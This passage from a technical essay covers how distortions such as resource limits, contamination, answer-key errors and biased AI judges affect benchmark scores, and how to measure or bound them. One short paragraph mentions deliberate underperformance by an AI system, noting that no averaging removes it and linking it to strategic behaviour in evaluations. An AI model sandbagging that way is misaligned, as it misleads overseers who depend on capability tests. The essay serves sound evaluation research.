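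Repeated runs average out a momentary memory spike or, if the evaluator spreads the runs over several days, a slow hour on the provider's servers, but they cannot average out a resource limit that applies to every run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processor limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement of the recommended limits. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Raising them further let the model use approaches that need a lot of memory.

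A tight limit is a distortion if the evaluator wants to know what a system can do with ample resources, but it is part of the task if she wants to know how well the system works on a small machine. In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's designers treated tight limits as a distortion and chose time, processor and memory limits that should not affect the final results.

Weak elicitation means testing a system without bringing out its full ability, for example with a poor scaffold or too little time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.1. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2. With up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared, which suggests that Terminus-2 had mainly made the model slower. Repeating the standard test would have measured the 20-point gap more precisely,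 but it wouldn't have revealed the model's full ability. Averaging over the two scaffolds wouldn't either, because weak elicitation only lowers scores and the average includes the weaker setup.

Deliberate underperformance could vary over runs, items and settings in ways an evaluator can't predict, so she can't rely on any kind of averaging to remove it. It would belong with the strategic behavior that *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) includes in its survey of evaluation failures.

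### When a distortion leaves rankings intact

Many evaluators only want to know which model is better, and they may reply that a stable distortion does no harm because it affects every model. The difference between the average scores of models A and B converges to

(θ_A − θ_B) + (d_A − d_B)

If the two distortions are equal, they cancel, and more items and runs improve the comparison. Unequal distortions also preserve the ranking if measured accuracy is the same increasing function of true accuracy for both models. For example, if every answer to 30% of the items is marked wrong, and each model does as well on the rest as it would have on the full set, every measured accuracy is 70% of its true value. The order stays the same, but the gaps shrink too, so detecting them takes roughly twice as many items. The order reverses only if d_B exceeds d_A by more than A's true lead.

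The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides a direct test. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, repaired them, and ran 19 agents on both versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, which supports the objection. But individual scores moved by up to 12 points, and some agents moved by up to three places. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained over 7 points more than the overall trend predicted, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the defects had cost the strong agents more. A high correlation across 19 agents is also compatible with errors near the top, because a shift of a few points can't reorder agents that are far apart. (Some of the movement may be run noise.)

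The condition is more likely to fail when models run at different times. In 12 of the 28 defective tasks, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the benchmark's release. Scores from before and after such a change are distorted differently, even though the items have the same names.

A fault that affects only some scaffolds can also distort comparisons between them. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-examined a public comparison on TAU-bench Airline, where agents change flight bookings for simulated customers. A general-purpose scaffold trailed one written for the benchmark by 13 points over nine models. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general scaffold often stopped without triggering that ending. Only 51% of its conversations were graded, compared with 98% for the specialized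 scaffold, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded them by the benchmark's own rule, the gap closed. Much of the correction came from tasks that pass as long as the database stays unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the general scaffold's accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. But all 23 of the newly passed conversations on those tasks contained the required change, so the leaderboard had recorded solved tasks as failures. Rerunning the agents with the same grader would have reproduced the error.

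Ordinary differences between scaffolds matter too. Messing used results from 17 models and six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to estimate how much a scaffold changes a particular model's score, beyond its effect on all models. This effect has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the standard deviation for the difference between two models is 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 neighboring pairs of models, but intervals that included this variation separated none.

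A distortion that leaves the ranking intact can still lead to a wrong decision if the decision depends on a threshold. This matters for tests of dangerous capabilities. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models these tests as estimates of a lower bound, where a test may miss a danger that exists but never detects one that doesn't, so the estimate can only be too low. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any system with an accuracy above 63% on a dangerous task. The system with a true accuracy of 65% and a distortion of −5 points should trigger them, but its score has an 81% chance of falling below the threshold with 200 items and a 99.7% chance with 2,000.

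## Measuring and removing a distortion

The developer in that example can't find out that the system is above her threshold without evidence that accuracy and distortion affect differently, such as scores under other prompts or an expert check of the marking. Every method that uses such evidence rests on an assumption that the scores alone can't confirm.

### Random wordings and set-ups

Suppose that the clumsy prompt format is one of many possible wordings, and that each shifts the score up or down by its own amount. The shifts average to zero over all the wordings and have a standard deviation of τ. If an evaluator draws K wordings at random and spreads n items with k runs each evenly over them, the K shifts partly cancel, and the variance of the score is

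Var(score) = τ²/K + σ_b²/n + σ_ε²/(nk)

With τ = 0.05, one run per item and the variances of the running example, the RMSE in percentage points is:

| Wordings | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

With 200 items, using ten wordings instead of one cuts the error from 6.1 points to 3.8. This takes no extra runs, because each wording covers 20 of the items. Using 2,000 items with a single wording would cut the error only to 5.1.

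The evaluator can compute an error bar without knowing τ. She averages the scores for each wording and divides the standard deviation of the ten averages by √10 to get the standard error. With so few averages, the 95% interval should extend 2.26 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. To estimate τ itself, she should run every wording on all 200 items. The item offsets then cancel, and noise spreads the averages by only 1.7 points if each wording shifts all items alike. With 20 different items per wording, item and run noise alone would spread the averages by 11 points and hide a τ of 5.

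The formula applies to anything the evaluator samples, including languages. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) tested four models on a multilingual question-answering benchmark. One model's scores had a standard deviation of 12.0 points between languages, but only about 1.5 points between replications within a language. An estimate of that model's average score across languages in general, based on ten random languages, would have a standard error of 3.8 points. Measuring each of the ten perfectly would reduce that error by less than 0.1 point.

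All of this requires shifts that average to zero over the settings that matter. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) assumes that they do for natural wordings. In the paper's experiment, seven small models answered questions from four LMEntry tasks (elementary questions about words) and four BIG-Bench Hard tasks (harder reasoning questions). Each question had 20 rewordings, drawn at random from about 150 instruction formats per task, which people and a language model had written. The average result over the rewordings differed systematically from the result with the original wording in 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task.

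The 150 formats are also a limited sample. If they are all tidy but real users write hurried fragments, the average over formats will still include any shift that the tidy formats share.

A new wording can also prevent the scoring software from reading a model's answers, without changing what the model knows. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a pipeline that could extract an answer from only 44% of one Qwen model's responses on TruthfulQA and counted the rest as wrong. Changing the format changed how many responses the software could read, so the apparent sensitivity to prompts came largely from the software. Evaluators who randomize wordings should first check that their software can read the answers to each one.

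### Auditing items and verdicts

Rewording the questions does not fix a wrong answer key. To measure marking errors, the evaluator can ask experts to re-mark a random subset of the results, and then use their findings to correct the total.

Suppose a system is marked as passing 60% of 2,000 items, and experts re-mark 100 of the results. They find seven correct answers marked wrong and two wrong answers marked correct, so the original marking understated the score by a net 5 points, and the corrected estimate is 65%. The correction for a single result is +1, −1 or 0, with a variance of 0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05² = 0.0875. Over 100 results, the mean correction has a standard error of 3.0 points, which gives the corrected estimate a total standard error of about 3.1 points. If the distortion is in fact 5 points, the uncorrected score has an RMSE of 5.1 points. Auditing 400 results would reduce the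 corrected estimate's standard error to 1.7 points.

A correction based on a small audit can also increase the error. If the true distortion were 2 points, the uncorrected score would have an RMSE of 2.3, but a correction based on 100 results would add about 3 points of noise.

The correction assumes that the experts are right and that the audited results are a random sample of all results. Published audits often violate the second assumption because they look mainly at failures. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop software and concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the agent had done the task and the checker rejected the result. In the other seven the task was impossible. For example, one task asked for the battery level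 of a virtual machine with no battery. The rate of wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 on WorkArena to 5 of 23 on each of WebArena and AssistantBench.

If an agent has an official success rate of 40% and 10.7% of its failures (16 of 150) were really successes, its true rate would be 6.4 points higher. But the researchers sampled no passes. If 16% of the agent's passes were also undeserved, the two errors would cancel out and its true rate would be 40%.

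The auditors' own errors also affect the measurement. Two AI models labeled all 150 recordings, and two groups of people independently labeled 104 of them, including every case on which the AI models disagreed. On those 104, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on who labeled them. Without screenshots, the AI models found only 8 and 6 wrongly rejected successes, compared with 14 and 10 when they had them.

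Audits of answer keys can miss errors in a similar way. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned subsets of fifteen older benchmarks by inspecting every question on which at least one of several leading models disagreed with the key. Of 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, they removed 27 as badly written and corrected the answers to three more. They call their counts lower bounds because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models happen to match the key, and those are also the faults that raise scores.

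Reviewing only the questions a model failed affects how far its score rises when a benchmark is repaired. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review six benchmarks. For four of them, the physicists saw only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. On one of the four, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% as the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. These figures imply about 96 correct answers per run before the review and 91 after it, so the score rose because there were fewer questions. Removing questions that no model could fairly answer is reasonable, but flawed questions that the model had passed even once stayed in.

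The evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, is cleaner. The physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped one. Ansari and colleagues used the same grading method before and after these changes, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

When the fault is in the grading software, the evaluator can fix it and re-mark every stored answer, which avoids sampling error. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) did this for 96 tax-law questions. Correcting the grading software raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 per model to between 87 and 91, with the same answers and answer key. This correction and a smaller one for questions whose correct answer is zero together moved the top-ranked of the three models to last.

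AI auditors make it affordable to check whole benchmarks, but people still need to review their findings. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, the agent found two thirds of the faults that the maintainers had independently repaired, and 58% of its findings closely matched one of those repairs. The 58% figure understates the agent's accuracy because the maintainers had missed some faults. Buchanan and colleagues tested their own AI auditor on 34 random tasks from a different collection, and people reviewed all 34. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the auditor's 14 flags but also found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer. If people also check unflagged tasks, an evaluator can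 estimate how many faults remain.

### Fresh and private items

To detect contamination, an evaluator needs items that the system can't have seen. An audit of the marking can't detect it, because a memorized answer is still correct. The difference between the system's accuracy on public items and on fresh ones is the gain from contamination plus the effect of any difference in difficulty, so the evaluator has to assume that the two sets are equally hard or measure how they differ.

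*CoEval* (2026) trained a very small Qwen model to memorize 200 public science questions and tested it on 100 fresh ones. The model scored 100% on the public questions and 74% on the fresh ones, a gap of 26 points. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5% and 81%, so the small model ranked first on the public set and second on the fresh set. The small model already had a gap of 10 points before the memorization, which leaves about 16 points attributable to memorization. Using GPT-4o-mini's gap to correct for difficulty would instead leave about 22 points, so a single correction doesn't suit every model.

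Differences in difficulty can hide contamination or look like it. The 28 models in *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, scored 3.8 points lower on average on its public items than on its private ones. This rules out a large net advantage on the public items, but some contamination could still be present if those items are harder. The evidence is more reassuring for *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from public and private items correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as much better on the public ones.

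Rewording public items takes less work than writing new ones and keeps the difficulty roughly constant, but much of what a model gains from a leaked item also helps it on the reworded version. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the wording of 100 test items. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, so comparing the two versions would show a gap of only 6 points. They estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%.

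Even new, private items may be contaminated. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private genomics test whose new questions were based on published case reports. A model may have read those reports and can then recall the answers instead of working them out.

### Comparing models that do not share the distortion

A distortion that affects all models equally cancels out when they are compared. In *From Small to Large* (2026), faulty medical answer keys affected the models almost equally. An AI auditor checked 612 questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, upheld 125 of its objections. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and changed their order only by moving one DeepSeek model ahead of another it had been tied with.

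Contamination is much less evenly shared. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question. Some models then wrote out other test questions that were not in the prompt, along with the correct answers. The researchers counted these items as leaked and recalculated the scores with no credit for them.

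| Model | Original average | Average with no credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. ERNIE originally led Hy3-preview by 5.3 points, but the adjustment lowers its score by 15.3 points more than it lowers Hy3-preview's, so subtracting one original score from the other would not have removed the distortion.

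Despite the reversal, ERNIE may not be the weakest of the four models, because giving no credit for leaked items also removes answers it could have worked out itself. If the method found every leaked item, ERNIE's average without leaks would lie between 68.6 and 85.2. The other three models' averages, with and without credit for leaked items, all fall within that range. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 80.1% of the items had leaked. ERNIE still solved about 86% of the rest, compared with 91% overall. It may have memorized some of those too, since the method counts only exact reproductions, so only fresh items could show how ERNIE ranks.

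Comparing scores on public and private items can show whether contamination might affect some models more than others. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. OpenAI's models scored an average of 8.4 points higher on the public half, and open-source models 3.8 points higher. A comparison between the two groups would therefore shift by 4.6 points depending on which half the evaluator used. *MCP-Atlas* treats this difference as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination, because the tasks in the two halves may suit different models.

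### Changing one limit at a time

An evaluator can change a model's memory limit, though she can't undo its training. If she varies one limit and keeps the model, scaffold and items the same, the change in score is the change in distortion. This assumes that nothing else changed and that she has chosen a reference setting, such as ample memory.

Repeated runs are useful here because the item offsets cancel, leaving mostly run noise. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times at each of several memory levels, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the standard memory. With the run-noise variance of 0.06 from the running example, the difference between two memory levels has a standard error of 0.7 points. With only one run per problem, the standard error would be 2.3 points, too large to detect an effect of this size.

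Varying the resource limit is also more informative than counting crashes. In Anthropic's experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, but the success rate didn't change detectably. When the limits were removed, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4 points. An evaluator who counted every crash as a lost success would have overestimated the distortion removed by the first change and underestimated that removed by the second.

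The size of the effect also depends on the system. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 10 points from removing the memory and time limits on Terminal-Bench 2, mostly from a handful of tasks that kept timing out. In Buchanan and colleagues' runs on version 2.1, timeouts ended 68% of failed attempts with the Claude Code scaffold but 18% with Gemini CLI, though the models also differed. A correction measured on one agent may therefore be wrong for another. Terminal-Bench's designers chose the limits for version 4.0 by first running the tasks with plenty of spare resources. That version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

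### Bounds on what remains

Sometimes the evaluator can't measure d but can defend a limit on its size. If d lies between −5 and +5 points, she widens her interval by 5 points on each side. A score of 60% on 200 items then gives 60 ± (6.8 + 5), or 48.2% to 71.8%. With 20,000 items, the interval is 54.3% to 65.7%, and no number of items can make it narrower than 10 points. Unlike the bell curve for d in the previous section, this method requires no assumption about which values within the range are likely.

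Opoku and Banahene apply the same idea to contamination. They measure the advantage of public wording on the benchmark and then on a control set of private items, where any such advantage must come from the rewriting. They assume that the effect of rewriting differs between the two sets by at most ρ. If the benchmark interval runs from L to U and the control interval from L_C to U_C, the advantage due to exposure lies between

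L − U_C − ρ and U − L_C + ρ

If the benchmark interval is 6 to 14 points and the control interval is −1 to 3, the result with ρ = 0 is 3 to 15 points, which indicates exposure. With ρ = 2 it is 1 to 17, and with ρ = 4 it is −1 to 19, which includes zero. The result indicates exposure only while ρ is below 3 points, so a reader who disagrees with the evaluator's choice of ρ can see whether it matters. In Opoku and Banahene's audit of five open models on two benchmarks, the upper limit was about 5 points or less in four of the ten cases and at most 21 points in the others. These limits apply only to the advantage from exact wording, which was the smaller part of the effect in their leak experiment.

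When two models are compared, the limit applies to the difference between their distortions. Anthropic recommends skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test set-ups are known to match. Suppose model A leads model B by 4 points with a standard error of 1 point, which gives an interval of 2 to 6. If unmatched set-ups could account for 3 points in either direction, the interval widens to −1 to 9, so model A may not be ahead.

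Some distortions can only lower a score, so the evaluator needs to widen only the upper end of the interval. Suppose the developer with the 63% threshold gets a score of 60% on 2,000 items. Her ordinary interval of 57.9% to 62.1% suggests that the system is below that threshold. If she accepts that a poor prompt could hide up to 5 points of ability, the upper end rises to 67.1% and she can't rule out that the system needs the extra safeguards. If she can't defend any limit on what the prompt might hide, the test gives her no upper limit on the system's ability.

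## Scores given by an AI judge

Many tasks, such as writing an essay, a summary or a reply to a customer, have no answer key, so an evaluator can use an AI model, called a judge, to grade the answers. A judge may be too strict or too lenient overall, and it may be stricter with some systems than with others. If the same judge grades every item, adding items does not remove either error, so both belong to the distortion d. Other judges make somewhat different errors, so an evaluator can use several to estimate and reduce part of this distortion.

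### Errors that depend on the pairing

A judge's overall strictness mostly cancels out when two systems are compared, because it affects both scores. Errors that depend on which judge grades which system don't cancel, and they can distort the comparison. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test, and grade all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.76 points higher than those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Claude scored its own 0.03 points higher than GPT-5.2's. Each average had a 95% interval of about ±0.13 points, so the choice of questions can't explain the disagreement. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place by its own grading and came last with all four other judges.

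Generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, divides the variance of a score among its sources. Suppose that J judges grade a system's answers to n items, R times each. Anand gives the error variance of the system's score, relative to other systems that the same judges graded on the same items, as

σ_δ² = σ_sj²/J + σ_si²/n + σ_sij²/(nJ) + σ_e²/(nJR)

The system-by-judge variance σ_sj² measures how much judges differ in which systems they favor. The system-by-item variance σ_si² measures how much systems differ in which items they do well on, and it also includes run noise if each system answers each item only once. The variance σ_sij² covers effects specific to one combination of system, item and judge, and σ_e² is the variation between repeated gradings of the same answer. Item difficulty and the judges' overall strictness don't appear because they affect all systems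 alike.

Adding items reduces every term except the first, which only more judges can reduce. For MT-Bench, on a scale from 0 to 5, Anand's figures are 0.286 for σ_si² and 0.267 for σ_sij², and his other results imply about 0.029 for σ_sj² and 0.10 for σ_e². The last column of the table gives the smallest statistically significant difference between two systems, 1.96 × √(2σ_δ²).

| Judges | Items | Error variance | Smallest significant difference |
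|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.051 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.037 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.48 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.029 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.030 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.010 | 0.28 |

Two judges with 30 items are about as precise as one judge with 1,000 items. Anand also found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on this scale. All of them were below 0.54 points, the smallest difference one judge can detect with the benchmark's 80 questions.

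An evaluator who only wants to know how one particular judge would rank two systems can ignore the first term, just as she can ignore item-sampling error when she only cares about benchmark accuracy. But most leaderboard readers want to know which system is better, and an error bar from resampling only the items is too narrow for that, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8 in Anand's data.

### How reliable a single judge can be

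Anand's estimates come from about 350,000 judgments. He tested 42 systems, made by combining 14 models with three prompt configurations each, and nine judges graded each answer three times from 0 to 5. He first had to fix the caching fault that had made the repeats identical. The items came from three public tests of open-ended answers (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set he built by keeping the items on which a few pilot systems differed most. Each set had between 17 and 42 items, and the systems tested on his own set were slightly different.

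The reliability of a score is the share of its variance between systems that comes from lasting differences between them, σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_δ²), where σ_s² is the variance of those lasting differences. With one judge and unlimited items, it approaches

σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_sj²)

For MT-Bench this is 0.044/(0.044 + 0.029), or 0.60. By convention, researchers often ask for a reliability of at least 0.8. The table gives the single-judge ceiling for each set of items and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items and three gradings per answer.

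| Items | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

The panel of six leaves out a deliberately weak judge, an older model and a second copy of one judge, which Anand accessed through a different provider. He treats the results from these six as his main ones, because an evaluator today would choose similar judges. All four ceilings are below 0.8 with nine judges, but only MT-Bench's is with six. Even that is uncertain, because the 95% interval for its ceiling runs from 0.68 to 0.87. The formula implies that there is a ceiling, but its height depends on which judges the evaluator would accept.

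It also depends on which systems are compared. Anand's 42 systems range from 2024 models to frontier models, which makes σ_s² large. Among ten frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores. A single judge would get the order of two neighbors in the top ten wrong 45% to 49% of the time, barely better than chance.

Better grading instructions can raise the ceiling without extra judges. Anand compared his general instructions with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, using the same 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges. Switching to the MT-Bench materials raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 (the match with the six-judge figure in the table is a coincidence). It also reduced the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items from 18 to 3.

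With MT-Bench's own instructions, two judges grading 30 items each reach a reliability of 0.75. A single judge needs 77 items to match them, which takes 77 gradings instead of 60. Reaching 0.78 takes either three judges with 30 items or one judge with 209. One judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of items. However, when the target is close to the highest reliability one judge can reach, a small change in the estimate of that ceiling changes the item count a lot. Before Anand restricted the comparison to matching data, the ceiling was estimated at 0.804, and one judge seemed to need 860 items to reach 0.80.

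### Choosing the better of two answers

A judge can read two answers to the same item and pick the better one instead of grading each answer separately. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, twice. For the 11 systems with complete data, the single-judge ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1. Without the oldest models, it was still at least 0.954. Judges who disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 may still agree that it is better than another answer, so σ_sj² was only 0.0011, compared with 0.0801 for σ_s².

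When AI judges compare two answers, they favor the one shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This advantage varied across systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so it does not cancel out when systems are compared. More items would not reduce it. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results balances it out, but this requires twice as many gradings.

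A ceiling of 0.986 doesn't mean that one judge can separate similar systems. The systems in this experiment won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons, and against differences that large, even a sizable judge error looks small. With σ_sj² = 0.0011, the smallest significant difference for one judge and unlimited items is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or 9.2 points. Anand's own figures are close to this limit, at 10.1 points with 500 items and 9.8 with 805. Most of the remaining error at these sample sizes therefore comes from the judge. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points, and 37 of the 53 were too small for one judge to resolve. (With only 11 systems and four judges, the estimate of σ_sj² is rough.)

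### Sharing the items among several judges

To use five judges without paying five times as much, Zhu and colleagues propose rotating them, so that the first judge grades the first item, the second judge grades the second, and so on. Each judge grades the same number of items, and its average strictness or favoritism toward a system cancels against that of the others. They tested this on MT-Bench with five gradings per question, treating the ranking by all five judges on all the data as correct. When a single randomly chosen judge did all the grading, the wrong model came first in 51% of trials. This fell to 27% when all five judges graded the same answer, and to 20% when each graded a different answer to the question.

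Rotating judges can't remove an error they all share, because the error remains in the panel's average. Related judges are especially likely to share errors. In Anand's test of five open-weight judges, models from different families disagreed roughly twice as much as models from the same family. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with a small effective number of votes, just as correlated items reduce a benchmark's effective size.

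A panel of AI judges can be highly consistent without being right. On SummEval, a set of expert-rated summaries, Anand went from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items. Reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving well before the largest panel. Replacing the AI judges with people would not have stopped individual judges from favoring particular systems. Relative to the differences between systems, the system-by-judge variance was 0.07 to 0.13 for the AI judges, 0.34 for the experts and 0.67 for crowd workers.

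### Judges that mark answers right or wrong

When a judge only decides whether an answer is correct, two error rates describe its mistakes. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that it passes and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it fails. For a system with true accuracy θ, the expected share of passes is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. A system with true accuracy θ then has an expected score of p = 0.15 + 0.80θ. A system with a true accuracy of 0.60 gets 0.57 from its correct answers and 0.06 from its wrong ones, for a total of 0.63. A system with a true accuracy of 0.90 gets 0.87. The expected gap is therefore 24 points instead of 30, and adding items does not change it. The expected score equals the true accuracy only at 0.75, where the two kinds of error cancel.

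If the evaluator knows the error rates, she can solve the equation for θ:

θ̂ = (p̂ − (1 − q₀))/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p̂ is the observed share of passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests. For the judge above, it subtracts 0.15 and divides by 0.80, which turns 0.63 back into 0.60 and 0.87 into 0.90.

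Correcting the score involves subtracting a constant, which doesn't change the standard error, and dividing by 0.8, which multiplies it by 1.25. With 200 items and a true accuracy of 0.60, the standard error is 3.4 points for the raw score and 4.3 for the corrected one. Perfect marking would give 3.5, so the corrected score from 200 items is about as precise as a score from 132 perfectly marked ones. Because the raw score has a three-point bias, the correction still lowers the RMSE, but only from 4.5 points to 4.3. With 2,000 items, it lowers the RMSE from 3.2 points to 1.3.

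The correction also doesn't make it easier to tell two systems apart. It widens the gap between them from 24 points back to 30, but the standard error of the gap grows by the same factor.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from answers that people have marked, and Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance:

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

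Here m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the human-marked set. Only the first term contains n, the number of judged items. With m₁ = m₀ = 100, the standard error at θ = 0.60 can't fall below 2.4 points, however many more answers the judge marks.

The judge's error rates must also apply to the system being tested. Suppose that systems A and B both have an accuracy of 0.60, but the judge passes 15% of A's wrong answers and 25% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more persuasive. B's raw score is then 4 points higher than A's. This false lead is another example of system-by-judge error, and correcting both scores with A's error rates increases it to 5 points.

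Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma seemed to be 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The divisor q₀ + q₁ − 1 was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Another method, which used human labels for each model separately, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval that still excluded the true difference.

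### How many human labels a judge can replace

The corrections so far require human labels, but a judge can still be useful when people mark only some of the answers. One method is to have the judge mark every answer and people re-mark a random subset of m. The evaluator then corrects the judge's overall score by the average difference between the human and judge scores on that subset. This works best when she also weights the judge's scores according to how well they match the human ones.

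The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. A share ρ² of the variance of the human verdicts is predictable from the judge's, and unlimited judge scores remove the sampling error in that part. The rest has to come from the human labels, so the variance falls from σ²/m to

σ²(1 − ρ²)/m

Using the judge therefore helps at most as much as multiplying the size of the human-labeled sample by 1/(1 − ρ²). *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) uses the Cramér-Rao bound to prove that no unbiased estimator can do better with the same pass/fail verdicts unless it also uses information about the individual questions.

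For the judge that passes 95% of correct and 15% of wrong answers, the gain shrinks as the tested system improves:

| System's accuracy | Judge's agreement with people | ρ² | Largest multiplication of the human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91% | 0.66 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 94% | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 94.5% | 0.37 | 1.6 |

In the last row, the judge's verdicts are right slightly less often than the system's answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever the verdicts are right less often than the answers but at least half the time. In that case, even unlimited judge scores improve the estimate no more than doubling the human-labeled sample would.

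Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A judge that passed everything would be right 950 times without providing any information. If a real judge is right no more than 950 times, it must reject at least as many correct answers as wrong ones, so at least half of its rejections are mistakes. In the best case, it rejects all 50 wrong answers and 50 correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.47, and the human sample is worth 1.9 times its size. This judge agrees with people on 95% of the answers, so high agreement does not guarantee that a judge will add much to the human sample.

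Judges can save more when they are clearly better at judging than the system is at answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit doubles to four times the human sample. This can happen when the judge is scoring a weaker model, or when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. Dorner and colleagues computed the limit for several models on MMLU and MT-Bench. With pass/fail verdicts, the limit exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often well below two.

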